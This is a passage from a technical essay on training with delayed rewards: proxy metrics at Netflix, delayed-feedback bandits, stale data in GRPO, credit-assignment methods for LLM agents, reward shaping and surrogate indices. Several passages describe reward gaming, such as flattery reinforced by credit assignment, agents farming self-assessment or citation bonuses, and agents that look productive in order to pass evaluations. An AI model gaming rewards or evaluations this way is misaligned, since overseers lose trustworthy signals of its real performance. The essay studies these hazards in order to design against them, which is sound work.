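Σ describes how the true effects on the two metrics vary together across past tests, Ω describes the noise from individual users, and Γ contains each metric's covariance with the north star. As n grows, the noise term approaches zero and the weight on the north star approaches 100%. With the settings of Chou's main simulation, the formula puts about 93% of the weight on the proxy when each group has 1,000 users and about 11% when each has 20,000.

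At Netflix, the north star was what Chou calls "plays" and the proxy was "clicks", which come before plays. Across 15 tests with 50 versions of the product, about 60% of versions had a statistically significant effect on clicks and about 25% had one on plays. For tests with fewer than about 2 million users per group, the best rule gave plays no weight. At the median size of about 5 million, it put 52% of the weight on clicks, and at 25 million it put about 90% on plays. But if Netflix had to choose a single metric, clicks gave better results than plays at every size in the data, so even 25 million users per group can be too few to rely on plays alone.

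The simulations also show that collecting more data on a biased signal can lead to more mistakes. Chou looked at changes with no true effect on the north star and counted how often each rule would launch them anyway. The rule that used only the proxy launched more of these changes as tests grew, because larger tests were better at detecting their real effects on the proxy. The combined rule launched fewer of them as tests grew.

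Neither study measures the effect of delay itself. Netflix observed plays and clicks in the same test, and Tripuraneni and colleagues compared proxies by their noise and alignment without varying how long each one took. Both show that a better-aligned metric becomes more useful as the sample grows. Delay reduces this benefit because fewer results have arrived by the time a decision is due.

For ordinary product changes, waiting apparently would not often change the decision. Sigerson and colleagues' participants thought that effects rarely change sign between the short and the long run. Sigerson and colleagues also cite an analysis of 200 Netflix tests in which the decision at two weeks would have matched the decision at two months 95% of the time. But people designed these changes and tested them one at a time. A training process tries far more variations and keeps whatever raises the reward,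 so it is more likely to find the exceptions, where short-run and long-run results would lead to different decisions.

Two months may also be too short to reveal a reversal. Sigerson and colleagues describe an experiment in which Facebook removed signals of content quality, such as penalties for clickbait, from some users' rankings. After a month, these users were more active than other users by most measures, with about 0.4% more impressions, but after two years they were less active.

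Another benefit of waiting, which the model of the two scripts leaves out, is that the effect itself may grow. A later measurement is noisier, but the effect it measures may be larger. On social media, according to the workshop's participants, the effect of a ranking change on daily users can take around a month to reach half its eventual size. If the effect approaches its full size exponentially, a two-week test captures only about 28% of it.

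### Learning while results are outstanding

So far the shop has run a test and then decided, but a learning system usually has to keep choosing before the results of its earlier choices arrive. The standard mathematical model is the multi-armed bandit, in which a learner repeatedly picks one of K options and sees only the reward of the option it picked. The learner's *regret* is the total reward the best single option would have earned, minus what the learner earned.

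Joulani and colleagues found that the cost of delay depends heavily on whether the world stays the same. In a *stochastic* problem, each option's rewards come from a fixed distribution. Joulani and colleagues take any algorithm designed for immediate feedback and put a queue in front of it for each option. Results wait in the queues until the algorithm asks for them, so from its point of view there is no delay. If it asks for an option whose queue is empty, the system keeps choosing that option until a result arrives. The expected regret is then at most

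regret without delay + Σ Δᵢ E[Gᵢ],

where Δᵢ is how much worse option i is than the best one, and Gᵢ is the largest number of results for option i that are outstanding at once.

Suppose the shop has two scripts, 1,000 customers a day and a 14-day lag, so at most 14,000 results are outstanding at once. If the worse script earns 0.02 less per customer on a scale from 0 to 1, the delay adds at most 0.02 × 14,000 = 280 to the regret. This is a one-off addition, the same whether the shop runs for one year or ten. It is also modest compared with the regret from noisy rewards. For UCB1, a widely used bandit algorithm, the rest of Joulani and colleagues' bound is about 5,100 over a year.

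In an *adversarial* problem, the rewards of each option can change arbitrarily, so last month's results may not apply now. Joulani and colleagues' method for this case runs many copies of the original algorithm, each of which waits for the result of one choice before making the next. With 14,000 results outstanding, the shop needs 14,001 copies, and each one learns from only about 26 customers a year. If regret without delay grows with the square root of the number of customers, this method multiplies that regret by about 118.

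Joulani and colleagues concluded that delay multiplies regret in adversarial problems, but they could show this was unavoidable only when the learner also sees what the other options would have earned. Later work found better algorithms for bandits. In *Improved Best-of-Both-Worlds Regret for Bandits with Delayed Feedback*, Schlisselberg, Lancewicki and colleagues (2025) give the optimal rate for K options over n rounds as √(Kn) + √D, where D is the sum of all the delays. With a constant delay of d rounds, D is about dn. Ignoring constant factors, regret with ten options and a delay of 100 rounds is about 13√n, compared with 3√n without delay and 32√n for the method with many copies.

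Delay adds a term in both kinds of problem, but in the adversarial kind that term keeps growing for as long as the system runs. Schlisselberg and colleagues also give an algorithm that comes close to the best possible rate in both cases without needing the case to be specified in advance. A shop's problem probably falls between the two. The value of honesty about screen resolution is stable, but the best television to recommend changes with every new model and sale. A result that takes a month to arrive may concern a product the shop no longer stocks.

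The stochastic bound also assumes that the delay doesn't depend on the outcome, which is false for returns. An angry customer may send a television back on the third day, but the shop can't count a sale as a success until the thirty-day window closes. If the shop trains on results as they arrive, it sees the failures first and will underrate the script it adopted most recently.

Some late outcomes are never available when they would be most useful. *Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2025) describes Spotify's attempts to recommend podcasts that people will still be listening to 60 days later. A show released last month has no complete 60-day results, so a system that waited for them would have no results for new releases, however many users tried them. Spotify instead kept updating a prediction of the 60-day outcome as partial results came in.

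### When the model has changed before the reward arrives

A language model changes with each training update, unlike the options in a bandit problem, which stay the same while the learner waits. By the time a late reward arrives, the response being rewarded may have come from a version of the model that is many updates old. Engineers call such training examples *stale data*. The shop can avoid them by freezing the assistant until all the results are in, but with a two-week lag it could then update the assistant only 26 times a year.

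The usual correction is *importance weighting*. If the old policy chose a reply with probability β and the current one would choose it with probability π, training multiplies that reply's contribution by π/β. Suppose the old assistant gave the honest reply 20% of the time and the flattering one 80% of the time, while the current assistant gives each 50% of the time. Each honest reply in the old data then gets a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, and each flattering reply 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. On average, the weighted data give the same estimate of reward as fresh data from the current assistant.

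These weights can become extreme. A language model writes a reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the weight of the whole reply is the product of the ratios for its tokens. If the current model makes each of 500 tokens just 1% more likely, the reply's weight is about 145. A few such replies can dominate an update, so the correction removes bias but adds noise. It also can't supply information about replies that the old model never gave.

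Many algorithms therefore use each token's ratio separately and *clip* it, limiting its effect outside a range such as 0.8 to 1.2. One example is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which is commonly used to train models to reason. It generates several answers to the same question and scores each by how far its reward is above or below the group's average. Clipping keeps the updates stable but discards part of the correction, so some bias returns as the model moves away from the one that produced the data.

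Researchers have studied how old training data can be mostly because generating long answers is slow, and updating the model in the meantime is more efficient than leaving processors idle. The rewards in this work arrive quickly, but the mathematical problem is the same when data are old because the reward was late. The lags in these experiments, however, are tens or hundreds of updates rather than weeks.

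Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, trained small Llama models with no special correction for staleness. They varied the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, and the number of updates between refreshes of the model that generates the data. Some runs collapsed, meaning the reward suddenly dropped. The largest learning rate that avoided collapse was roughly inversely proportional to the number of updates between refreshes, so data ten times as stale required a learning rate about a tenth as large. In runs that collapsed, a smaller learning rate delayed the collapse roughly in proportion, so a long period of improvement didn't prove that a run was stable.

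The number of updates between data refreshes, multiplied by the size of each update, is roughly how far the model can move before new data arrive. Song and colleagues found that the safe limit on this product is about constant. If the same holds when rewards are delayed, the shop can't make up for a two-week lag by making more updates during it. Each lag would allow the same amount of change, so doubling the lag would halve the amount of safe learning in a year. A theoretical guarantee in *DORA* (2026) suggests a similar limit, since its penalty for stale data is proportional to the maximum lag, counted in updates, multiplied by the largest change in the policy per update.

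Other studies also found that staleness hurts, but they differ on how much of the damage can be avoided. *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026) compared several algorithms on an 8-billion-parameter model and found that accuracy fell for all of them as updates per batch of data rose from 4 to 16. *BAPO* (2025) found that staler data made training less stable and the model's choices less varied, which leaves it with fewer alternatives to learn from. In contrast, *RLAX* (2025), which describes a large training system, set limits of 16 and 32 updates in its main run and saw no slowdown. It concludes that the effect depends on the workload and that engineers should check for it before each large run.

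Corrections can let models train on older data. *Sampler Replay* (2026) trained two models with fewer than a billion parameters on data up to 63 updates old. On an arithmetic puzzle, two methods that used weights to reduce the influence of mismatched data succeeded, while the methods without such weights failed. On school mathematics problems, only one of the two weighted methods improved the reward. The weights also make the updates smaller, so part of their benefit may come from making the model change more slowly, as expected from Song and colleagues' results.

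*How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) argues that old data still contain much useful information, and traces the instability to updates that lower the probability of a bad answer the current model would already almost never give. Widening the clipping range from 0.8–1.2 to 0–5 restored fast early learning, which suggests that clipping had been discarding useful signal along with the harmful updates.

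The most optimistic result comes from a method that accounts for how unlikely an old action is under the current model. In runs of 1,000 updates, *Delightful Policy Gradient under Distributed Friction* (2026) drew its data at random from the current model and its last 100 versions, and the method still made fewer errors than any competing method did with a delay of one update. *Enhancing Reasoning for Diffusion LLMs via Distribution Matching Policy Optimization* (2025) avoids the growing ratios by using weights that don't depend on the current model, and reports largely stable training with 24 updates on the same batch.

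A shop that updates its assistant once a day is well within these limits, since a two-week lag is then only 14 updates. A shop that updates it every five minutes would be training on data about 4,000 updates old, far outside the range of these experiments. It would have to make its updates very small or less frequent, or train on a signal that arrives sooner.

Training only on results that arrive quickly avoids the wait but introduces bias. *Asynchronous LLM Post-Training* (2026) notes that systems that discard slow answers can favour short ones. Similarly, a company that trained only on projects that finished within a month would teach its system mostly about small projects.

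### When to pay a bonus

Employers face a version of this problem when they pay bonuses. A loan officer's decisions are easier to judge after some of the loans have gone bad, but a bonus paid ten years from now is a weak incentive today. In *Only time will tell*, Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp (2017) ask how long an employer should wait. In their model, the employee chooses once, at the start, between careful and careless work, and careful work costs the employee an extra Δc. The employer can't see the choice but sees evidence about it over time, and can commit in advance to a payment that depends on that evidence.

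Their measure of the evidence at time t, I(t), compares how likely the best possible record is under each choice. For loans, the best record is no default so far, and

I(t) = 1 − (probability of no default if careless)/(probability of no default if careful).

At the start I(0) = 0, because a loan that nobody has had time to default on reveals nothing. A higher I(t) lets the employer pay less, since a careless employee is less likely to collect the bonus. But the employee discounts the future at a rate that is higher than the employer's by Δr, so each year of delay requires a larger payment. The employer's expected cost is

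Δc × e^(Δr·t)/I(t),

and it is lowest at the time when

d log I(t)/dt = Δr.

The employer should keep waiting as long as the evidence improves by a larger percentage each year than is lost to delay.

Suppose careful loans default at a rate of 5% a year, careless ones at 15%, and Δr is 10% a year. Then I(t) = 1 − e^(−0.1t). Paying after one year costs the employer about 11.6 times Δc, because most careless loans haven't defaulted yet and the bonus has to be large to make care worthwhile. Paying after the optimal 6.9 years costs 4 times Δc, and paying after 15 years costs 5.8 times. Paying far too late is therefore much less costly than paying far too early, although that depends on the numbers.

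This formula applies when the employee would take the job anyway. If the employee has good alternatives, the employer has to offer a certain total value, and the best contract may pay on two dates. The early payment makes the job worth taking with little added cost from delay, and the late one provides the incentive to be careful. Hoffmann and colleagues' 2021 version also covers employees who want a steady income, which gives the employer a reason to spread payments out. Regulators have made similar judgments in their rules. At the time of the 2017 draft, United Kingdom regulators required banks to defer executives' bonuses for at least three years and made the bonuses subject to recovery for seven.

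The rule also applies to training if we count the loss from waiting as the designers' loss, since a language model isn't impatient for its reward. During a delay, the shop keeps using a worse assistant and its data become outdated. The designers should still wait only while the proportional gain in information from another week of results exceeds the proportional loss from the delay.

In Hoffmann and colleagues' model, the employer remembers every earlier observation, so its evidence can only improve with time, even if each new observation is noisier than the last. A shop that replaces ratings with returns, by contrast, discards some evidence. If it keeps both and weights them well, it should do at least as well as with either alone, as Chou's combined rule did at Netflix.

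But weighting evidence well requires knowing how careless work would affect it. An employer may have decades of records on bad loans, but designers often don't know in advance how an assistant will game its ratings. The loan officer in the model also makes a single decision and can't change the evidence afterwards. The shop's assistant makes many decisions before a customer renews, and each one can affect both the renewal and the evidence about the others.

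## Tracing a late reward back to the decisions that earned it

Suppose the shop's assistant sends a customer ten messages and the only reward arrives thirty days later, which is 1 if the customer has kept the television and 0 if not. Only the third message affects the result. In it, the assistant recommends one of two televisions, only one of which has the resolution the customer needs. Customers keep the right television 90% of the time and the wrong one 10% of the time. The other nine messages are about delivery slots and wall brackets.

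A *policy-gradient* method changes the policy's parameters in the direction

Σ A ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ), summed over the ten messages.

Here π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability that the policy gave to message aₜ in situation sₜ, and the gradient term is the change in parameters that makes that message more likely. A is the *advantage*, which is how much better the reward was than expected. With a single reward at the end, all ten messages share the same A. If the customer keeps the television, training makes both the good recommendation and the remark about wall brackets more likely.

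Suppose the assistant chooses between two versions of each message with equal probability, and one parameter controls each choice. The gradient term is then +0.5 for one version and −0.5 for the other. Half of all customers keep their television, so A is +0.5 after a success and −0.5 after a failure. Every parameter therefore moves up or down by 0.25. The third message's parameter moves toward the right television 90% of the time, so its average move is +0.2. The other nine parameters are equally likely to move either way, so their average move is zero.

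The update is therefore right on average, but the random drift takes many conversations to average out. After 100 conversations, the average move is about 0.2 for the third message and typically about 0.025 for each of the others. If the conversations had 100 messages, 99 parameters would drift at random instead of nine, and the shop would need 11 times as many conversations to keep the combined drift as small.

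Random events that affect the score make this worse. They add up over a long conversation, as they do over a year of waiting, and training then applies the noisier score to more messages. If each message adds independent noise to the score and this noise dominates, the total variance of the update grows with the square of the number of messages.

### Comparing attempts at the same task

GRPO, the common training method that scores several attempts against their group average, has the same weakness. Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, give its advantage for attempt i as

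Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − μ)/σ,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. If four of eight simulated conversations with the same customer end in a kept television, μ and σ are both 0.5. Every message in a successful conversation gets +1 and every message in a failed one gets −1. The comparison stops an easy customer from making all of the assistant's messages look good. But it compares whole attempts, so the remark about wall brackets still gets +1 whenever it shares a conversation with the right recommendation.

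Tan and colleagues point out a second problem, that μ describes the chance of success at the start. Once the assistant has recommended the right television, that chance is already 90%, and a success from there is only slightly better than expected. GRPO still credits the tenth message as if the chance were 50%. GRPO also gets no training signal from a group in which every attempt gets the same reward. If an agent succeeds 1% of the time, about 92% of groups of eight will contain no successes.

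Engineers accept these weaknesses because the main alternative requires a second model, often as large as the first, to predict rewards. GRPO saves the memory that second model would use, but it needs repeated attempts at the same task. These are easy to get in a simulator but not from real customers, who can buy their first television only once.

### Predicting the outcome at every step

That second model is called a *critic*. It estimates a *value function* V(s), the total reward still to come from situation s, and *actor-critic* methods use its estimates to judge the policy's actions. They rely on the *temporal-difference error*,

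δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ),

which is the reward from one step plus the change in the prediction. With a perfect critic and γ = 1, the prediction in the shop stays at 0.5 for the first two messages and then moves to 0.9 or 0.1 after the third. The error is +0.4 or −0.4 at the third message and zero at the others, except that the last step absorbs whatever luck remains when the real result arrives. A single conversation now identifies the message that mattered.

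A real critic must learn its predictions from the same scarce late rewards. At first it might predict 0.5 everywhere, so only the last step has an error. In the simplest version of temporal-difference learning, the critic adjusts each prediction toward the next one, so information about the outcome moves back one step at a time. Most methods speed this up by also crediting each action with later errors, weighting an error l steps later by (γλ)ˡ. With γ = 1 and λ = 0.8, the third message receives about 21% of an error at the tenth message, but about 0.03% of an error at the fortieth.

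This rule treats recent actions as more important. In *Improving Reward-Based Hindsight Credit Assignment*, Ramesh, He and colleagues (2026) consider that too simple for some problems. Critics can also be hard to train. Tan and colleagues quote earlier results in which PPO with a critic slightly outperformed GRPO on simulated household tasks with a 7-billion-parameter model, succeeding 80.4% of the time against 77.6%. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, PPO did far worse than GRPO, at 54.4% against 72.8%.

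RUDDER, a method from 2019, trains a model to predict the final return as the episode unfolds, then gives the reward at the steps where the prediction changes. In the shop, a good recommendation would receive its 0.4 immediately, leaving the policy with almost no delay to learn across. The difficulty shifts to the prediction model, which still needs enough finished episodes to learn which steps matter.

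### Hindsight credit assignment

A critic predicts the outcome from the actions, while *Hindsight credit assignment* (HCA), also from 2019, infers the actions from the outcome. It learns h(a | s, u), the probability that the policy took action a in situation s given a later outcome u, and divides this by π(a | s), the policy's ordinary probability of taking that action.

In the shop, the assistant recommends the right television half the time, but 90% of the customers who kept their television had received that recommendation. The ratio is 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 for the right television and 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 for the wrong one. Whether a customer kept the television doesn't depend on which version of a message about delivery slots they received, so the ratio is 1 for both versions. Training then pushes both versions up equally, and the pushes cancel because the two probabilities must add up to 1. The irrelevant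 message therefore gets no update, whereas the ordinary method would give it a random one. The credit also doesn't shrink as the time between a decision and its reward grows.

Ramesh and colleagues prove that with accurate ratios, and rewards as the outcomes, the expected return from an action is

Q(s, a) = E[Σ γᵏ × h(a | s, rₜ₊ₖ)/π(a | s) × rₜ₊ₖ], summed over k ≥ 0.

The original version of HCA used future states as the outcomes, which fails if a state records what happened earlier. For example, the final transcript of a conversation shows which television the assistant recommended, so h is 1 for the messages it sent and 0 for all others, and the method reduces to the ordinary policy gradient. A 2023 method, Counterfactual Contribution Analysis (COCOA), instead uses future rewards, which reveal an action only to the extent that the action affected them.

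COCOA applies the ratio to later rewards but handles the immediate reward in the ordinary way, so noise in immediate rewards enters the update in full. R-HCA, a method from Ramesh and colleagues, applies the ratio to both immediate and later rewards. In a one-step test with a perfect hindsight model, this reduced the variance of the update from 5.99 to 0.11. They prove that R-HCA's variance is never higher than COCOA's in one-step problems or when the only reward comes at the end, though it can be higher in other problems.

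Their main experiment varies delay and noise separately. A fruit falls down a grid for 39 steps while the player moves a paddle to catch it, earning +1 for a catch and −1 for a miss. The paddle freezes after the first L steps, so a smaller L means a longer delay between the last useful move and the result. Every step except the last also gives a random reward of +κ or −κ, whatever the player does. Over an episode, these rewards add noise with a standard deviation of about 9 when κ = 1.5 and about 3 when κ = 0.5.

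With the higher noise, R-HCA did well at every L. The ordinary actor-critic method failed almost completely when the paddle froze after four steps, and caught up only when the paddle could move until the end. With the lower noise, the actor-critic method was the best at nearly every L. A long delay alone therefore did not make the actor-critic method fail; it failed when noisy rewards also arrived during the delay. For the shop, this suggests scoring a recommendation on something narrow, such as whether the customer returned that television, and leaving out everything else the customer did that month.

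Actor-critic methods also did far better than all the hindsight methods at landing a simulated spacecraft, where rewards for speed, tilt and leg contact closely follow the actions. Ramesh and colleagues suspect that when a reward mixes several factors, it is hard to infer which action produced it. Hindsight models' probabilities also depend on the current policy, so the models can't reliably learn from data from older policies, which may be the only data available when rewards arrive late.

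### Methods for language-model agents

Learning h is much harder for a language model, whose actions are whole passages of text, than for a paddle with three possible moves. Several methods from 2026 avoid this problem, and most of them were tested on two simulations. In ALFWorld, an agent carries out household tasks through text commands, such as cleaning an object and putting it away, in up to 50 steps. In WebShop, it searches an online store for a product that matches a description and buys it.

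Tan and colleagues' method, HCAPO, adds the successful ending to the model's prompt and measures the probability the model then assigns to each of its earlier actions. It divides each probability by the average for all actions in the attempt and multiplies the attempt's reward by the result. It then standardises this product and adds it to the GRPO advantage. The extra calculation took about 8.3% of training time. On WebShop, agents trained with HCAPO needed about 5.8 steps per attempt, compared with 7.8 for GRPO, which is consistent with unnecessary steps getting less credit.

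Dividing by an average only roughly approximates true hindsight credit, though. Suppose a routine click has a probability of 0.99 whether or not the ending is known, so its true ratio is 1. Knowing the ending might raise the probability of an unusual search that won the task from 0.1 to 0.6, a ratio of 6. If the average in that attempt is 0.8, HCAPO scores the click at about 1.24 and the search at 0.75. HCAPO ignores negative hindsight signals in successful attempts, so the search wouldn't lose credit, but the click could gain some.

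Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *GraphHCA*, avoid estimating h altogether. If a task ends in either success or failure and every action has a predictable effect, Bayes' rule gives

h(a | s, success)/π(a | s) = P(success after a)/P(success before a).

In the shop this is 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, the same ratio as before. The method therefore needs only the chance of success in each state. It combines a group of attempts into one graph by merging identical states, then works backwards from the endings. A failed attempt can still earn credit for reaching a state from which other attempts succeeded. These calculations took 0.062% of the running time.

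When Zhu and colleagues judged each state by its best observed continuation instead of the average one, success on ALFWorld with a 1.5-billion-parameter model fell from 95.7% to 90.1%. One short success can make a state look good by this measure even if nine in ten attempts from it fail. But the method depends on different attempts passing through identical states, which can happen in virtual kitchens but almost never in conversations with customers.

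*Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces GACA, which combines GRPO's score for the whole attempt with step credit, which compares the actions that different attempts took after the same observation. Step credit is more specific but rests on few examples. GACA gives it more weight at steps where the model's output had low probability, on the theory that these steps involved a real choice. With the smaller model on ALFWorld, whole-attempt credit alone reached 85.9%, step credit alone 84.6%, the best fixed mixture 93.1%, and the adaptive mixture 96.9%. Shuffling the adaptive weights among the steps of each attempt reduced this to 88.5%, so it mattered which steps received them.

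The table gives success rates in per cent, with the GRPO result reported alongside each method followed by the method's own.

| Method | ALFWorld, 1.5B | ALFWorld, 7B | WebShop, 1.5B | WebShop, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HCAPO | 72.8 → 87.0 | 77.6 → 91.4 | 56.8 → 68.5 | 66.1 → 73.8 |
| GraphHCA | 71.1 → 95.7 | 73.4 → 96.9 | 64.1 → 81.3 | 75.4 → 82.4 |
| GACA | 72.8 → 96.9 | 77.6 → 98.2 | 56.8 → 81.0 | 66.1 → 83.6 |

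All three gains are large, but they aren't a reliable way to rank the methods. The two GRPO figures for the larger model on WebShop differ by 9.3 points, which is more than HCAPO's gain there. GACA's ALFWorld figures come from one training run per model size. The smaller model was evaluated every five updates and its best result was reported, which biases the figure upwards. That model was at 92.2% after 150 updates, the length of the GraphHCA runs.

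Longer tasks make it harder to tell which decisions earned the reward. In *Self-Credit*, Yin, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained agents at Meta to answer questions that require many searches through a collection of documents. When an agent's history grows too long, it writes a summary and cites the earlier turns that held important evidence. If the attempt succeeds, the training method gives the cited turns extra credit. The method then compares attempts at the same question. Turns cited only in successful attempts get a larger bonus, turns cited in both successful and failed attempts get no bonus, and turns cited in several failed attempts get a larger penalty.

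On the BrowseComp-Plus test, an 8-billion-parameter model scored 40.6% with Self-Credit, compared with 27.7% with GRPO and 32.1% with the best competing methods. A 32-billion-parameter model scored 47.0%, compared with 33.3% and 41.4%. The test has only 83 questions, so Self-Credit's 5.6-point lead over the best competitor with the larger model is about five questions. With a different small model, Self-Credit also beat the best competitor on two sets of web research tasks, scoring 39.2% against 34.3% on GAIA and 16.7% against 12.0% on xBench-DeepSearch.

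### Redistributing a reward or adding a new one

Critics, RUDDER and hindsight ratios are all ways to divide the same final reward more accurately. If their estimates are perfect, they make policy updates less noisy without changing the average update. They therefore don't protect against gaming of the final reward, and may speed it up. If flattery in the fourth message brings customers back, good credit assignment will pick out that message and reinforce the flattery.

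Other methods add a score for each step, which the agent can also game. In *Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), an agent writes a short assessment of its progress before every action. Training converts these assessments into rewards of +0.1, 0 or −0.1 and adds them to the reward for completing the task. With these added rewards at full strength, an agent that rated its progress positively at all 50 steps of an ALFWorld task would collect 5 points from them, compared with 1 point for succeeding.

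Wang and colleagues limit this danger by varying the weight of the self-assessments in the reward. The weight is zero for the first 40 updates, rises to its full value by update 50, and falls back towards zero between updates 70 and 80. With a 4-billion-parameter model, success on ALFWorld was 86.7% with GRPO, 91.4% when the agent wrote assessments that earned no reward, and 96.9% when they also counted as rewards. An added score can therefore help even if it would be unsafe to maximise for long. Wang and colleagues say that keeping theirs indefinitely would pull the final policy away from the real task.

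Some added rewards don't have this problem. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed in 1999 that designers can add

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from state s to state s′ without changing which policy is best. Φ is a *potential*, a number that the designers assign to every state. With γ = 1, the additions over an episode are

[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + [Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_T₋₁)] = Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

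The potentials of all the states between the first and the last cancel. If the designers set the potential of every final state to zero, the shaping rewards add up to −Φ(s₀), which no action can change.

Suppose the shop wants the assistant to find out what customers need and gives it 0.1 points for every clarifying question. The assistant can ask twenty questions and earn 2 points, twice the reward for a kept television. The shop could instead set the potential to the share of the customer's requirements that the assistant has established. A useful question then earns something at once, a repeated question earns nothing, and the assistant has to give back its gains at the end. A badly chosen potential can slow learning, but it doesn't change the best policy. However, if the designers forget to set the final potential to zero, Φ(s_T) remains as a bonus for finishing in a state that looks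 good, and the assistant can game that bonus.

GraphHCA's credits have nearly this form, because each one is the change in the logarithm of the estimated chance of success. Before rescaling, they add up to a total that depends only on the starting state and whether the attempt succeeded, so an agent can't raise it by taking extra steps that look promising.

Self-Credit is less secure. It multiplies the credit from the real outcome, so a cited turn in a failed attempt never earns a positive score. But citing more turns in a successful attempt increases the total credit, and Yin and colleagues note that a model could cite every turn. When they removed the larger penalty for turns repeatedly cited in failed attempts, the 8-billion-parameter model learned to search excessively and didn't commit to an answer. Its score fell to 26.5%, slightly below GRPO's. They think it was over-optimising the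 bonus for citations.

The most common source of added scores is a *process reward model*, which is trained to rate each step of an attempt. Collecting human ratings for every step is expensive, so developers often train these models on outcomes, by running many attempts from the same point and recording how often they succeed. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* shows that training can favour the wrong policy if the reward for a step is simply the chance of eventual success after it.

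For example, suppose one opening message raises the chance of a sale from 50% to 80%, and nothing later changes it. Another approach leaves the chance at 50% for nine messages and raises it to 100% with the tenth. Adding up the chances after all ten messages gives 8 for the first approach and 5.5 for the second, even though the second always succeeds. Rewarding each message for the change in the chance gives totals of 0.3 and 0.5, which correctly ranks the second approach higher. The paper proves that rewarding each action by how much better it is than the average action in the same state always preserves the best policy, whichever policy finishes the attempts.

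That proof assumes accurate estimates, and training will push a policy toward steps that the model overrates. A similar error in testing could hide the problem. In *The Horizon Gap*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) survey 1,547 papers on agents for long tasks and find that researchers are replacing single final scores with step-level ones in both training and evaluation. They warn that the two may share the same bias if they rely on the same assumptions about what counts as progress. An agent that had learned in training to look productive could then pass the evaluation by doing the same.

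### How much information a final score contains

Credit assignment would matter less if step-level scores added little information to final scores. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* studies this for learning from a fixed set of recorded episodes. Its method fits a reward for each step so that the rewards in every episode add up to the observed total, then trains on these fitted rewards. This is like working out the prices of individual groceries from many receipts that show only totals, which is possible if people buy different combinations.

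With n recorded episodes of H steps, the error this adds is at most proportional to

H^(3/2) × √(C/n).

C measures how well the records cover what the new policy will do, as the largest ratio between how often the new policy takes some action in some state and how often the recorded policy took it. The paper concludes that learning from final scores is no harder than learning from step scores, apart from factors that grow as a power of H. Those factors can still be large, since going from ten steps to a hundred could require up to a thousand times as many episodes for the same guarantee.

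C compares single steps rather than whole episodes. If a new policy is twice as likely to take each of ten independent actions, the single-step ratio is 2, but the ratio for the whole episode is 2¹⁰ = 1,024. The paper proves that learning from totals depends on the single-step ratio, provided that different episodes pass through the same states. Errors that cancel in one episode then show up in another that shares only part of its path. When a language model writes text, though, each state usually contains everything written so far, so the last state is effectively the whole episode and C can grow as fast as the whole-episode ratio. Learning from final scores is then still not much worse than learning from step scores, but both may need enormous amounts of data.

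The result changes when the learner has to collect its own data. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, give an algorithm that learns from final scores alone and comes within ε of the best policy after a number of episodes roughly proportional to

C_cov × d × H³/ε².

Here d measures the complexity of the functions the learner uses, and C_cov measures the variety of situations that different policies lead to. The guarantee assumes that these functions can represent the true rewards and values, as well as the results of the algorithm's intermediate calculations. The algorithm must solve a difficult optimisation problem in every round, so it shows what is possible in principle more than how to train a large model.

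The two-stage method that works on recorded data can fail when the learner collects its own data. Chen and colleagues show that if a learner first fits step rewards and then explores according to them, a wrong fit can keep it from ever collecting the data that would correct the mistake. In the worst case, no number of episodes is enough to correct it. Their algorithm avoids this by choosing the rewards and values together, favouring combinations that fit the data and allow a high return.

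They also find problems in which final scores are exponentially worse than step-level scores. In one, the learner knows exactly how actions lead to states, and the reward is a fairly simple function of d features. Existing algorithms need about d²/ε² episodes when each step is scored, but the number any algorithm needs grows exponentially with d when only the total is given. This problem has just two steps, so step-level feedback can be worth collecting even when episodes are very short.

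## Predicting the late outcome from early signs

A shop that cares whether customers still buy after a year can judge each new version of its assistant after only a month. Its records of earlier customers show what they did in their first month and whether they stayed. The shop can use these records to fit a formula that predicts from a customer's first month whether they will stay, then apply it to the new assistant's customers.

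An early measurement used in this way is called a *surrogate*. Medical researchers have long relied on surrogates, for example when they judge a cancer treatment by tumour size because survival takes years to observe. In *The Surrogate Index*, Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025) showed how to combine several surrogates into one prediction and worked out the conditions under which that prediction is correct.

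### Building the index

The method uses two groups of customers. The experimental sample, E, consists of recent customers whom the shop randomly assigned to the old or the new assistant. The shop knows what they did in their first month but not whether they will stay. The observational sample, O, consists of earlier customers whose late outcomes the shop already knows. The shop doesn't need to know which assistant they used.

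For each customer, Y is the late outcome and S is the list of surrogates, such as visits and returns in the first month. X is what the shop knew before the chat, such as past spending. W is 1 for the new assistant and 0 for the old one, and P records which sample the customer belongs to. The *surrogate index* is

μ(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x, P = O],

which is the average late outcome of earlier customers with the same early measurements and background. The shop calculates this for everyone in the experiment and compares the average for the two assistants.

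If the index is a weighted sum, the predicted effect is easy to calculate. Suppose each extra visit in the first month is associated with a 5-percentage-point higher chance that the customer stays, and each product return with a 20-point lower chance. If an assistant adds 0.4 visits and prevents 0.1 returns per customer, its predicted effect on the chance of staying is 0.4 × 5 + 0.1 × 20 = 4 percentage points.

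The prediction is correct on average under three assumptions. *Unconfoundedness* is

W ⊥ (Y(0), Y(1), S(0), S(1)) | X, P = E,

where ⊥ means "is independent of", and Y(1) and Y(0) are the outcomes a customer would have with the new and the old assistant. Among customers with the same background, the choice of assistant must have nothing to do with how they would respond. Random assignment guarantees this.

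*Surrogacy* is

W ⊥ Y | S, X, P = E.

Once the shop knows a customer's background and first month, knowing which assistant they used must not improve its prediction of whether they stay. In practice, this usually means that the assistant can affect the late outcome only through the surrogates.

*Comparability* is

P ⊥ Y | S, X.

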